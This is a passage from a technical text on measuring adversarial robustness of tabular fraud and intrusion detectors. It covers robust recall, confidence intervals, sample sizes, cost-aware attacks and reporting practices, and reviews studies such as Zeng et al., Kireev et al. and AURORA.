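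When an evaluator attacks only the frauds, the strongest attack on ROC AUC is again to lower each fraud's score as far as the budget allows, because lowering one fraud's score can never improve its rank against any legitimate payment. Hou and colleagues describe attacks on ROC AUC as computationally difficult because the measure compares every positive with every negative, but that difficulty does not arise here. The same attack gives the worst case for average precision, so the minimised scores that give robust recall at any threshold also give both areas.

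Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, evaluate ROC AUC in this one-sided way for a different task, recognising images unlike those a classifier was trained on. In the notation used here, their measure is

worst-case ROC AUC = P(min *s*(*x′*) > *s*(*z*)), with *x* a random positive and *z* a random negative

where the minimum covers every change within the budget. An attack gives an upper limit on this probability, and a certificate gives a lower one. When the task was to tell photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, a standard detector's ROC AUC fell from 97.3% to 0% under attack. Their certified detector fell from 98.3% to somewhere between 53.3% and 54.1%.

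Even a range this narrow does little to constrain performance at any single threshold. Meinke and colleagues also looked for a guarantee on the false-positive rate when the detector catches 95% of the rows it should, but no method, including theirs, could give a useful one.

Later work shows that how an evaluator sets the budget also matters. *DRAUC* (2023) limits the average movement over the whole dataset instead of each row's movement. In its example, one positive has a value of 0.99 and 99 negatives have a value of 0.01. Moving the positive below the negatives takes ROC AUC from 1 to 0, but the average movement over the 100 rows is only about 0.01. The same average budget allows larger changes to each positive as positives become rarer, so a detector would look less robust on a table with fewer frauds even if each fraud were no easier to disguise. Setting a separate budget for each fraud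 avoids this.

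## How many positives an evaluation needs

Robust recall, attack success rates and the areas under both curves are estimates from a limited number of positive rows. The bank's detector still flagged 200 of 500 frauds after the attack. With 500 other frauds from the same criminals, the count might have been 190 or 215. Robust recall depends only on the frauds, so testing another million legitimate payments would not make its estimate more precise. It would only improve the estimates of the false-positive rate and of any threshold based on that rate.

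### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Suppose a detector still flags *k* of *n* positives after an attack, and let *p* = *k*/*n*. The Wilson interval, whose formula appears in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, has the limits

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

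with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 5 of 10 positives, this is (0.692 ± 0.365)/1.384, or 24% to 76%. The table compares it with the usual textbook interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which assumes that *p* has a normal distribution.

| Positives still flagged | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
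| 200 of 500 | 35.7% to 44.3% | 35.8% to 44.4% |
| 388 of 407 | 93.3% to 97.4% | 92.8% to 97.0% |

The textbook interval fails when positives are few or recall is near 0% or 100%, and it can also fail on large samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculate that with a true share of 0.5% and 592 trials, the "95%" interval contains the true value only 79% of the time. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one, the Jeffreys interval. For larger samples, they find that several alternatives, including Wilson's, give nearly the same answer.

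The margin is widest when recall is 50%, where Wilson's formula gives *z*/(2√(*n* + *z*²)). A margin of five points then takes about 381 positives, or 385 by the textbook formula, and a margin of one point takes about 9,600. Given each dataset's prevalence, a random sample with 385 positives would need about 770 rows of the phishing data, 77,000 of the bank's payments, or 223,000 of CCFD, which is more than three-quarters of that dataset.

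When recall is low, attack success rates have wider margins of error than robust recall, because they are calculated only on the positives the detector caught before the attack. If a detector catches 50 of 500 frauds, the margin of error on its attack success rate can be as large as 13 percentage points.

### Ten card frauds

Zeng and colleagues sampled a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that sample, so each test set has only about 2% of the dataset's positives. The fourth column below gives the largest possible margin of error for recall measured on that test set. The last column gives the neural network's PR-AUC without an attack, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

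| Dataset | Test rows | Positives | Largest margin | Clean PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 5,700 | 10 | 26 points | 0.683 ± 0.189 |
| Sparkov | 25,900 | 155 | 8 points | 0.626 ± 0.033 |
| IEEE-CIS | 11,800 | 413 | 5 points | 0.433 ± 0.033 |
| Lending Club | 26,800 | 5,400 | 1 point | 0.308 ± 0.003 |

Sparkov and Lending Club have almost equally large test sets, but the margin is about six times as wide on Sparkov.

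On CCFD, PR-AUC under the main attack was 0.598 ± 0.262. With three seeds, a conventional 95% interval for the mean extends 0.65 in each direction, which covers every possible PR-AUC. When a test set has ten frauds, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers average precision by about 0.1. Two or three such moves among the roughly 30 frauds in the three test sets would therefore produce the drop from 0.683 to 0.598. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds may be too few for a dataset this imbalanced.

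The same uncertainty affects their comparison of defences on CCFD. The undefended network scored 0.598, and its interval includes the ensemble's score of 0.794 ± 0.074, so the data can't show that the ensemble is better. The data also can't show whether adversarial training, at 0.580 ± 0.225, helped or hurt.

### One botnet row

The CTU-13 test set used by Simonetto and colleagues has about 407 botnet rows, so each row changes recall by about a quarter of a percentage point. The apparent drop in STG's robust recall with adversarial training, from 95.3% to 95.1%, is a difference of one row (388 to 387).

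The attack on Lending Club probably used only a sample of the defaults, and the sampling error is visible. The adversarially trained STG network caught 17.2% of all defaults in the test set but 15.6% of those in the attack sample. Its robust recall of 12.1% should be compared with the 15.6%, since comparing it with the 17.2% would overstate the attack's damage by about 1.6 points.

ACI-IoT-2023 contains only five rows of ARP spoofing, and Raj and colleagues had one of them in their test set. The Wilson interval for recall is 21% to 100% if a classifier detects that row, and 0% to 79% if it misses the row under adversarial attack. The second interval is far too wide to call the intrusion undetectable. UDP floods have 142 test rows, enough to measure recall to within about eight percentage points.

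### What a reported standard deviation covers

A robustness result can vary because the attack involves random choices, training starts from random values, and the test set is a sample. A Wilson interval covers only the variation from sampling the test set. A standard deviation over "seeds" covers only the variation from whatever the researchers changed between runs.

Simonetto and colleagues report results over five seeds. Clean recall has a standard deviation of 0.000, so apparently only the attack varied, while the networks and test rows stayed the same. Undefended STG on CTU-13 also has a standard deviation of 0.000 under attack, but its robust recall of 388 out of 407 still has a margin of error of about two points from sampling the test rows. Undefended VIME had a robust recall of 40.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points between attack runs, about twice the 2.4 points expected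 from sampling the test rows.

Zeng and colleagues reused each data split "within each seed", which suggests that each new seed meant a new split, a newly trained model and a new attack. If so, their standard deviations combine variation from all three. Raj and colleagues used a single seed, so variation between runs can't be estimated from their results.

On clean data, the choice of rows usually affects test results more than the training seed does. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, changed one source of randomness at a time on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and the networks' random starting values generally caused less than half as much. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) also found that changing the data subsets moved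 test results more than changing the model seed.

Robustness may depend much more on the training seed than accuracy does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images for which they could certify the networks' decisions had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the largest figure among the several perturbation budgets tested. All ten networks were tested on the same 100 images, so the difference did not come from the test sample. The effect on fraud detectors could be much smaller, because these were small image classifiers and 28.9 points was the largest figure. Still, if a defence gains five points with one training seed, the gain may be due to chance.

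Repeated runs do not add positives. Testing 407 botnet rows with five attack seeds gives 2,035 results, and treating these as independent would shrink the margin for STG from two points to about one. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, avoids this mistake by taking a majority vote over three runs for each image and calculating Wilson intervals from the number of images. It reports the variation between seeds separately.

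An evaluator with several attack runs should count a fraud as missed if any run disguised it, because robust recall is defined by the attacker's best feasible change. A majority vote would only show the result of a typical run.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same frauds

Two classifiers can have overlapping confidence intervals even when one is clearly better. Suppose that under attack, classifier A still flags 60 of 100 frauds and classifier B flags 50. Their Wilson intervals are 50% to 69% and 40% to 60%. But both classifiers were tested on the same frauds, so only the frauds that one flagged and the other missed help show which is better.

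McNemar's test uses only the frauds on which the classifiers disagree. If the two classifiers are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B. The table shows two ways to get the same totals.

| | Only A flags | Only B flags | p-value | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same frauds | 12 | 2 | 0.013 | 3 to 17 points |
| Often different frauds | 30 | 20 | 0.20 | −4 to 24 points |

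The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the classifiers are equally good. In the first case, it is the probability that 14 coin tosses land 12–2 or more unevenly in either direction. Published recall figures are not enough to run the test, because they don't show which frauds each classifier caught.

The test needs at least six disagreements to reach the usual 0.05 level, and with exactly six they must all favour the same classifier. On a test set with ten frauds, one classifier would therefore have to catch at least six that the other missed. Comparing many classifiers requires a stricter threshold. *ARMOR++* corrects for 12 comparisons with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. A's lead in the first row would not meet that threshold.

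ROC AUC and PR-AUC are not simple shares of the frauds, so their confidence intervals need a different method, such as the bootstrap. The evaluator repeatedly draws a sample of the same size from the test rows, with replacement, and recalculates the area each time. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. Frauds and legitimate payments need to be drawn separately. If the evaluator draws from all 5,700 CCFD test rows together, the number of frauds will often range from 4 to 16, and PR-AUC will change partly because prevalence does.

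Each bootstrap draw should use the same rows for both classifiers, or for one classifier before and after an attack, so that the evaluator can calculate an interval for the difference. Zeng and colleagues' standard deviations on CCFD do not provide such an interval, so the drop of 0.085 could be more certain than it looks from the spread of the two scores. The bootstrap does not require new attacks, because the evaluator can reuse the score of each attacked row. But it cannot make up for having too few positives. If a detector catches all ten frauds in a test set, it also catches every fraud in every redrawn sample, and the interval for recall is 100% to 100%.

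### Repeated frauds on one card

These methods assume that the outcomes for different positives are independent. A thief who uses one stolen card five times in an afternoon may make five similar payments, and a detector that misses one will probably miss the others. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that correlated errors make results more variable than they would be if the errors were independent.

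If each card has *m* frauds and the correlation between outcomes on the same card is *r*, the effective number of frauds is about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With 500 frauds on 100 cards and a correlation of 0.5 between frauds on the same card, the effective sample size is 500/3, or about 167. The largest margin of error for recall grows from 4.4 percentage points to 7.5. Surveys that sample several people from one household have the same problem, and *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the Wilson interval to such data. An evaluator can also bootstrap whole cards instead of single payments.

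The problem may be worse for CTU-13. Its botnet rows come from only three captures, so many of them describe the same infection. The interval of 92.8% to 97.0% is at best a guide to recall on more traffic from those infections, and is little help in predicting recall on a new botnet.

### Getting more positives into the test

Zeng and colleagues' sampling removed 90% of both the frauds and the legitimate payments. They could have kept every fraud and sampled only the legitimate payments. With the same share held out for testing, the CCFD test set would then have had 98 frauds instead of 10, and only about 90 more rows.

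After this kind of sampling, precision and PR-AUC need correcting, but recall and the false-positive rate do not. If the evaluator keeps one in ten legitimate payments, each false alarm has to count ten times. The bank's detector would raise about 50 false alarms in such a sample and catch 400 frauds, so its precision would appear to be 89%. Counting each false alarm ten times gives the correct figure, 400/(400 + 500), or 44%. Having fewer negatives also makes low false-positive rates harder to measure. On the CCFD test set, a rate of 0.1% would be only six false alarms.

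Cross-validation lets an evaluator test every fraud. The evaluator divides the data into five parts, or folds, and trains five classifiers, each on all but a different fold. For each classifier, the evaluator then attacks the frauds in the fold left out of its training. Combining the five results gives a robust recall based on all 492 frauds.

| Design for CCFD | Frauds tested | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|
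| Sample a tenth of all rows, test on a fifth | 10 | 26 points |
| Keep every fraud, test on a fifth | 98 | 10 points |
| Keep every fraud, pool five folds | 492 | 4 points |

Pooling requires training five classifiers, each with its own threshold. The result describes the training method rather than any single classifier, and the interval is approximate because the five classifiers share most of their training data. Bouthillier and colleagues also prefer repeated resampling to a single fixed test set, because resampling makes small improvements easier to detect.

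When positives are scarce, the evaluator should attack every one that the detector catches. This is often feasible even with a slow attack, since the negatives only need to be scored. When there are tens of thousands of positives, as in the full Lending Club test set, a random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points.

None of these designs can give a precise estimate of recall on ARP spoofing in ACI-IoT-2023, which has only five such rows. Cross-validation could test all five, but even if a classifier caught every one, the interval for its recall would be 57% to 100%. A useful estimate would require recording more of these intrusions.

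## Reporting results for the attacked class

Each choice described so far, from the rows the attacker changes to the number of frauds in the test, can change a robustness figure by many percentage points. Readers can judge the figure only if those choices are reported with it. The table below lists them for the bank's detector. The threshold, the attacker's limits and the infeasible attempts are new to the example.

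| Entry | Result for the bank's detector |
|---|---|
| Positive class | Fraudulent payments |
| Test set | 500 frauds and 99,500 legitimate payments |
| Prevalence | 0.5%, both in the test set and in deployment |
| Threshold | 0.12, chosen on clean validation data for a false-positive rate of 0.5%, then frozen |
| Rows attacked | The 400 detected frauds |
| Attacker's limits | Device, email address and card, for up to $25 per payment |
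| Clean recall (95% interval) | 400 of 500, or 80% (76% to 83%) |
| Robust recall (95% interval) | 200 of 500, or 40% (36% to 44%) |
| False-positive rate (95% interval) | 500 of 99,500, or 0.50% (0.46% to 0.55%) |
| Precision in deployment | 44% without the attack, 29% with it |
| Infeasible attempts | 60 of 400, treated as failed attacks |

If a report doesn't name the positive class, a reader could take steady recall on repaid loans as evidence that nobody can disguise a default. If it omits the counts, a reader could give a result from ten frauds as much weight as one from 500. The threshold entry guards against a 0% success rate like the one on German Credit, where the attacks and the classifier used different thresholds. The entry on attacked rows shows that 40% is not an average over both classes, and that nobody has tested the detector against attackers who want false alarms.

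Clean recall belongs next to robust recall, because a detector that catches few frauds even without an attack could otherwise look as if the attack had ruined it. The intervals show how uncertain the scores are, so a reader is less likely to prefer a rival just because it scores 42%. The false-positive rate shows whether a detector catches disguised frauds by flagging everyone. A bank that planned its staffing from a balanced test set would expect 99% of alerts under attack to be real, but the precision entry shows that only 29% would be.

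The last entry counts frauds for which the attack found a row that passed the detector but broke a rule of the data. If the bank's own checks would not reject those 60 rows, robust recall is 28% instead of 40%. A large count may also mean that the attack ignored the rules, as in the filtered results of Zeng and colleagues. They recommend reporting the damage to predictions together with the feasibility of the attacks.

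### When only some fraudsters adapt

Clean recall describes a world in which no fraudster adapts to the detector, and robust recall one in which they all do. Let α now stand for the share of frauds whose perpetrators adapt (it no longer means a limit on the false-positive rate). Then

expected recall = (1 − α) × clean recall + α × robust recall

If a quarter of the bank's frauds come from people who adapt, expected recall is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%, or 70%. The detector catches 350 frauds and still raises 500 false alarms, so precision is 41%. The last column uses the earlier costs of $196 per missed fraud and $4 per false alarm.

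| Share who adapt, α | Expected recall | Precision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 44% | $21,600 |
| 10% | 76% | 43% | $25,520 |
| 25% | 70% | 41% | $31,400 |
| 50% | 60% | 38% | $41,200 |
| 100% | 40% | 29% | $60,800 |

The bank usually can't measure α. When it learns that it missed a fraud, it rarely knows whether someone disguised the payment or it already looked ordinary. Past data also reflect how fraudsters responded to the previous detector. A new detector gives them new reasons to adapt, and α can rise quickly once a working method spreads. Melo and colleagues suggest testing a robust model on data from before and after a known change in fraudsters' behaviour. This would provide some evidence, but they had no such dataset.

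The formula also assumes that, before adapting, the fraudsters who adapt make payments as detectable as other fraudsters' payments. With α at 25%, 125 frauds adapt. If all 125 are detected frauds that the attack can hide, recall falls to 55%. If they are the 100 frauds that the detector already missed and 25 that the attack can't hide, recall stays at 80%. People whose payments the bank has blocked have the most reason to adapt, so true recall is probably below 70%.

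An evaluator can still vary α to find where the decision changes. Suppose a second detector has the same false-positive rate, a clean recall of 72%, and a robust recall of 60%. It catches more frauds than the first once α exceeds 0.08/0.28, or about 29%. The bank then has to judge only whether α is likely to be above or below 29%, which is easier than estimating α.

### The operating measure in the Feedzai study

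Melo and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 1% and divided it by the largest possible area, which gives the average recall over that range. Their undefended detector scored 0.42 on clean data, and a random ranking would score 0.005.

The average is useful to a reader who doesn't yet know how many false alarms the staff can handle. A bank that has already chosen a false-alarm rate needs recall at that rate, but the study reports this only for the undefended detector before any attack. Its results under attack are all partial areas.

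The partial area is an average of recalls, so the formula for α applies to it too. If adversarial training had prevented the whole 30% loss from moderate attacks, the benefit would have outweighed the 4% to 7% loss on clean data once α exceeded a threshold of 13% to 23%. It prevented most of the loss from attacks but not all, so the real threshold is somewhat higher.

Precision is harder to recover from the study. Melo and colleagues kept every card with fraud but only 5% of the cards without it, so 1.2% of the online payments in their data were fraudulent. At that prevalence, the undefended detector's recall of 58% at a 1% false-positive rate implies a precision of 41%. If cards without fraud account for nearly all legitimate payments, the real prevalence is about a twentieth as high, and precision would be about 3%. A results table that listed test and deployment prevalence separately would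 have shown the difference.

### What an attack costs and earns

Recall gives equal weight to a $5 fraud and a $5,000 fraud. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure attacks in money instead. The cost of an attack, *c*, is the total the attacker pays to change each field. The gain, *g*, is what a successful attack brings in. Utility is the attacker's profit, *g* − *c*.

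The paper models two attackers. One has the same fixed budget for every row. The other wants a profit of at least *m*, so it will spend up to *g* − *m* to disguise a payment of *g*. If *m* is $50, that is up to $150 for a $200 payment and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 one. For both attackers, the search changes one field at a time, choosing the change that moves the score furthest per dollar. The median cost of the attacks it finds equals that of the cheapest possible attacks, but a few cost over 100 times the minimum.

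For IEEE-CIS, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change three fields. Based on darknet prices, they set the cost of a different device type at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at $20. The attacker gains the amount of the payment. Kireev and colleagues also used HomeCredit, a table of about 300,000 home loan applications, where costs run from $0.10 for applying on another weekday to $1,000 for changes such as a fake diploma. In the extended version of the paper (2022), an applicant can also raise their credit score by paying $10,000 to share a good borrower's credit. Each payment halves the gap to a perfect score of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.875 takes two payments, or $20,000.

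Averaged over three classifiers, attacks on IEEE-CIS succeeded 45% of the time with a $10 budget and 57% with $30. A new card costs more than $10, so the 45% came from changes costing at most $0.30. With no budget limit the success rate is 68%, which is puzzling because all three changes together cost $20.30, within the $30 budget.

The average profit per successful attack was between about $10 and $125 on IEEE-CIS, depending on the classifier. On HomeCredit it was $400,000 to $600,000, but that average includes the whole loan as profit, which is correct only if the attacker never repays any of it. Both averages leave out failed attempts. The attacker in this model can query the classifier freely before making a payment, whereas a real thief might lose a card with each trial. Melo and colleagues include that risk in their penalty for changing the amount, but they measure that penalty in points,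 so it can't be subtracted from the dollar value of a fraud.

Kireev and colleagues also don't report the false-positive rate. They give 50% as the accuracy of guessing on IEEE-CIS, so they presumably balanced the classes. At the original prevalence, calling every payment legitimate would be right 96.5% of the time. Their neural network was 77% accurate, so if its errors were split evenly between the classes, it flagged about 23% of legitimate payments. A bank would need a detector that flags far fewer, which might be easier to evade.

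### Training against a profit-seeking attacker

Kireev and colleagues also trained networks against each attacker. On IEEE-CIS, training against an attacker with a $30 budget lowered accuracy from 77% to 66%. Blanking out the three fields an attacker could change gave 68.5%, and no attacker in this threat model could evade that classifier. Blanking out the changeable fields is a useful baseline for any defence, but few evaluations include it.

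Training for a profit-seeking attacker gives each row its own budget, *g* − *m*, and so protects valuable rows most. On HomeCredit, it reduced attack success by 40% with no loss of accuracy, even with *m* set at $1 million. Training with the same budget for every row did little against profit-seekers on HomeCredit, and a budget of $4,000 sometimes raised their profits. In the extended version, the attacker could also increase the payment on IEEE-CIS, at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar. Profit-based training was still better than no defence, but stricter settings were no longer consistently better.

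These results depend on the assumed prices. A defender can use low estimates, since a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. But Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the defender also has to know the attacker's aim, budget and gains.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) builds on this work with attack budgets of $10 for IEEE-CIS, $1 for the BAF table and $100 for a credit table. It reports a 24% gain in robust accuracy for a tree-based classifier on IEEE-CIS. The budgets measure the attacker's effort in dollars, but robust accuracy still weights every row equally.

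### A few large frauds

Suppose the bank's 500 frauds consist of 480 payments of $100 and 20 of $2,500. They total $98,000, so the average is still $196. Two detectors with the same false-positive rate face the same attack.

| | $100 frauds missed | $2,500 frauds missed | Robust recall | Money lost to fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 300 | 0 | 40% | $30,000 |
| Detector B | 180 | 20 | 60% | $68,000 |

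Detector B catches 100 more frauds than Detector A but loses more than twice as much money. Recall weighted by value is 69% for A and 31% for B.

Profit also affects who adapts. If a disguise costs $150, nobody will buy one for a $100 fraud, so only the 20 large frauds will be disguised. α is then 4% by number and 51% by value. If a detector used to catch all 20 and the disguise now hides them, recall falls only from 80% to 76%, but fraud losses rise from $10,000 to $60,000.

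The results table therefore needs a row for the value of missed frauds, with its own confidence interval. That interval will be wide because the result depends mostly on 20 payments, and recall on 20 payments has a margin of error of up to 20 points.

### What studies report now

All 53 papers reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues measure how often an attack works, mostly as a success rate or robust accuracy. Only four add measures such as F1 or the ROC curve, which the review describes as particularly important when classes are unbalanced. Six report the detection rate under attack as a fraction of the original rate. That fraction is 0.5 for the bank, but it would also be 0.5 for a detector whose recall fell from 10% to 5%.

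| Practice | Papers out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Considers whether altered rows are feasible | 44 |
| Restricts which fields the attacker can change | 33 |
| Enforces relationships between fields | 28 |
| Tests the attack against a defence | 19 |
| Uses only one dataset | 12 |
| Considers whether altered rows look plausible | 11 |

The review singles out one paper, on credit scoring, for measuring success by the money the bank lost. Kireev and colleagues' study, also among the 53, measures the attacker's profit, which is not the same as the bank's loss. The consequences of errors have not become a common concern the way feasibility has. The review's checklist of eight practical considerations has no item for the decision threshold, the false-positive rate or the number of positives.

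In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA, a newer tool that runs several attacks. Its report gives accuracy before and after each attack, a confusion matrix of changed predictions and a check for impossible rows. They tested it on 1,000 network flows, using an intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a decision-tree method.

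Of the 1,000 flows in the sample, 737 were malicious, a far higher share than on a working network. The detector had 99.7% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 2.15%. If one flow in a thousand were malicious, that false-positive rate would limit precision to about 4%, even with perfect recall and no attacker.

### A single score from 0 to 100

AURORA also condenses its results into one score:

score = 100 − (targeted success + changed predictions + relative loss of accuracy)/3

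All three terms are percentages. The first is the share of attacked rows that end up in the class the attacker wants. AURORA reduces the first two terms when altered rows are impossible or far from the originals. It then calculates one score from the average over all attacks and another from the strongest attack for each term.

| Attacks used on the intrusion detector | Average score | Worst-case score |
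|---|---|---|
| Adapted to tabular data | 65 ("robust") | 13 ("not robust") |
| Original versions | 83 ("very robust") | 73 ("robust") |

There is a reasonable case for such a score. Silva and colleagues point out that existing toolkits leave users to choose and interpret their own metrics. Many people who approve models for use are not specialists, and a fixed formula helps them compare models. It also makes it harder for a developer to publish only the most flattering metric.

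The same detector scores anywhere from 13 to 83. The original HopSkipJump changed 82% of predictions, but adjusting for its unrealistic rows cut this to 0.12%. A version adapted to tables changed 43%. The 0.12% figure raises the score, even though it came from an unsuitable attack and is weak evidence about the detector. Silva and colleagues warn that the score is no "silver bullet" and that users could misjudge a model this way.

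The score is even less informative when positives are rare. If an attack hides all 400 of the bank's detected frauds and changes nothing else, targeted success is 100%, but only 0.4% of all predictions change and accuracy falls by 0.4%. The detector no longer catches any fraud, yet it scores 66, or "robust". On a test set with 500 frauds and 500 legitimate payments, the same failure would score 38, or "weakly robust". A detector that flagged every payment would score 100, because no attack could change its predictions.

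For the intrusion detector, the most useful result is robust recall on malicious flows, which is one of the inputs to the score. The strongest targeted attack got 623 of the 737 malicious flows classified as benign, leaving a robust recall of about 15%. An operator can act on that figure but can't calculate it from a score of 13.

An organisation that needs one number to rank detectors is better off using robust recall at a false-positive rate its staff can handle. A bank that knows its costs can use expected loss at a stated α instead. Either number can go at the top of the results table, as long as the rest of the table is also reported.
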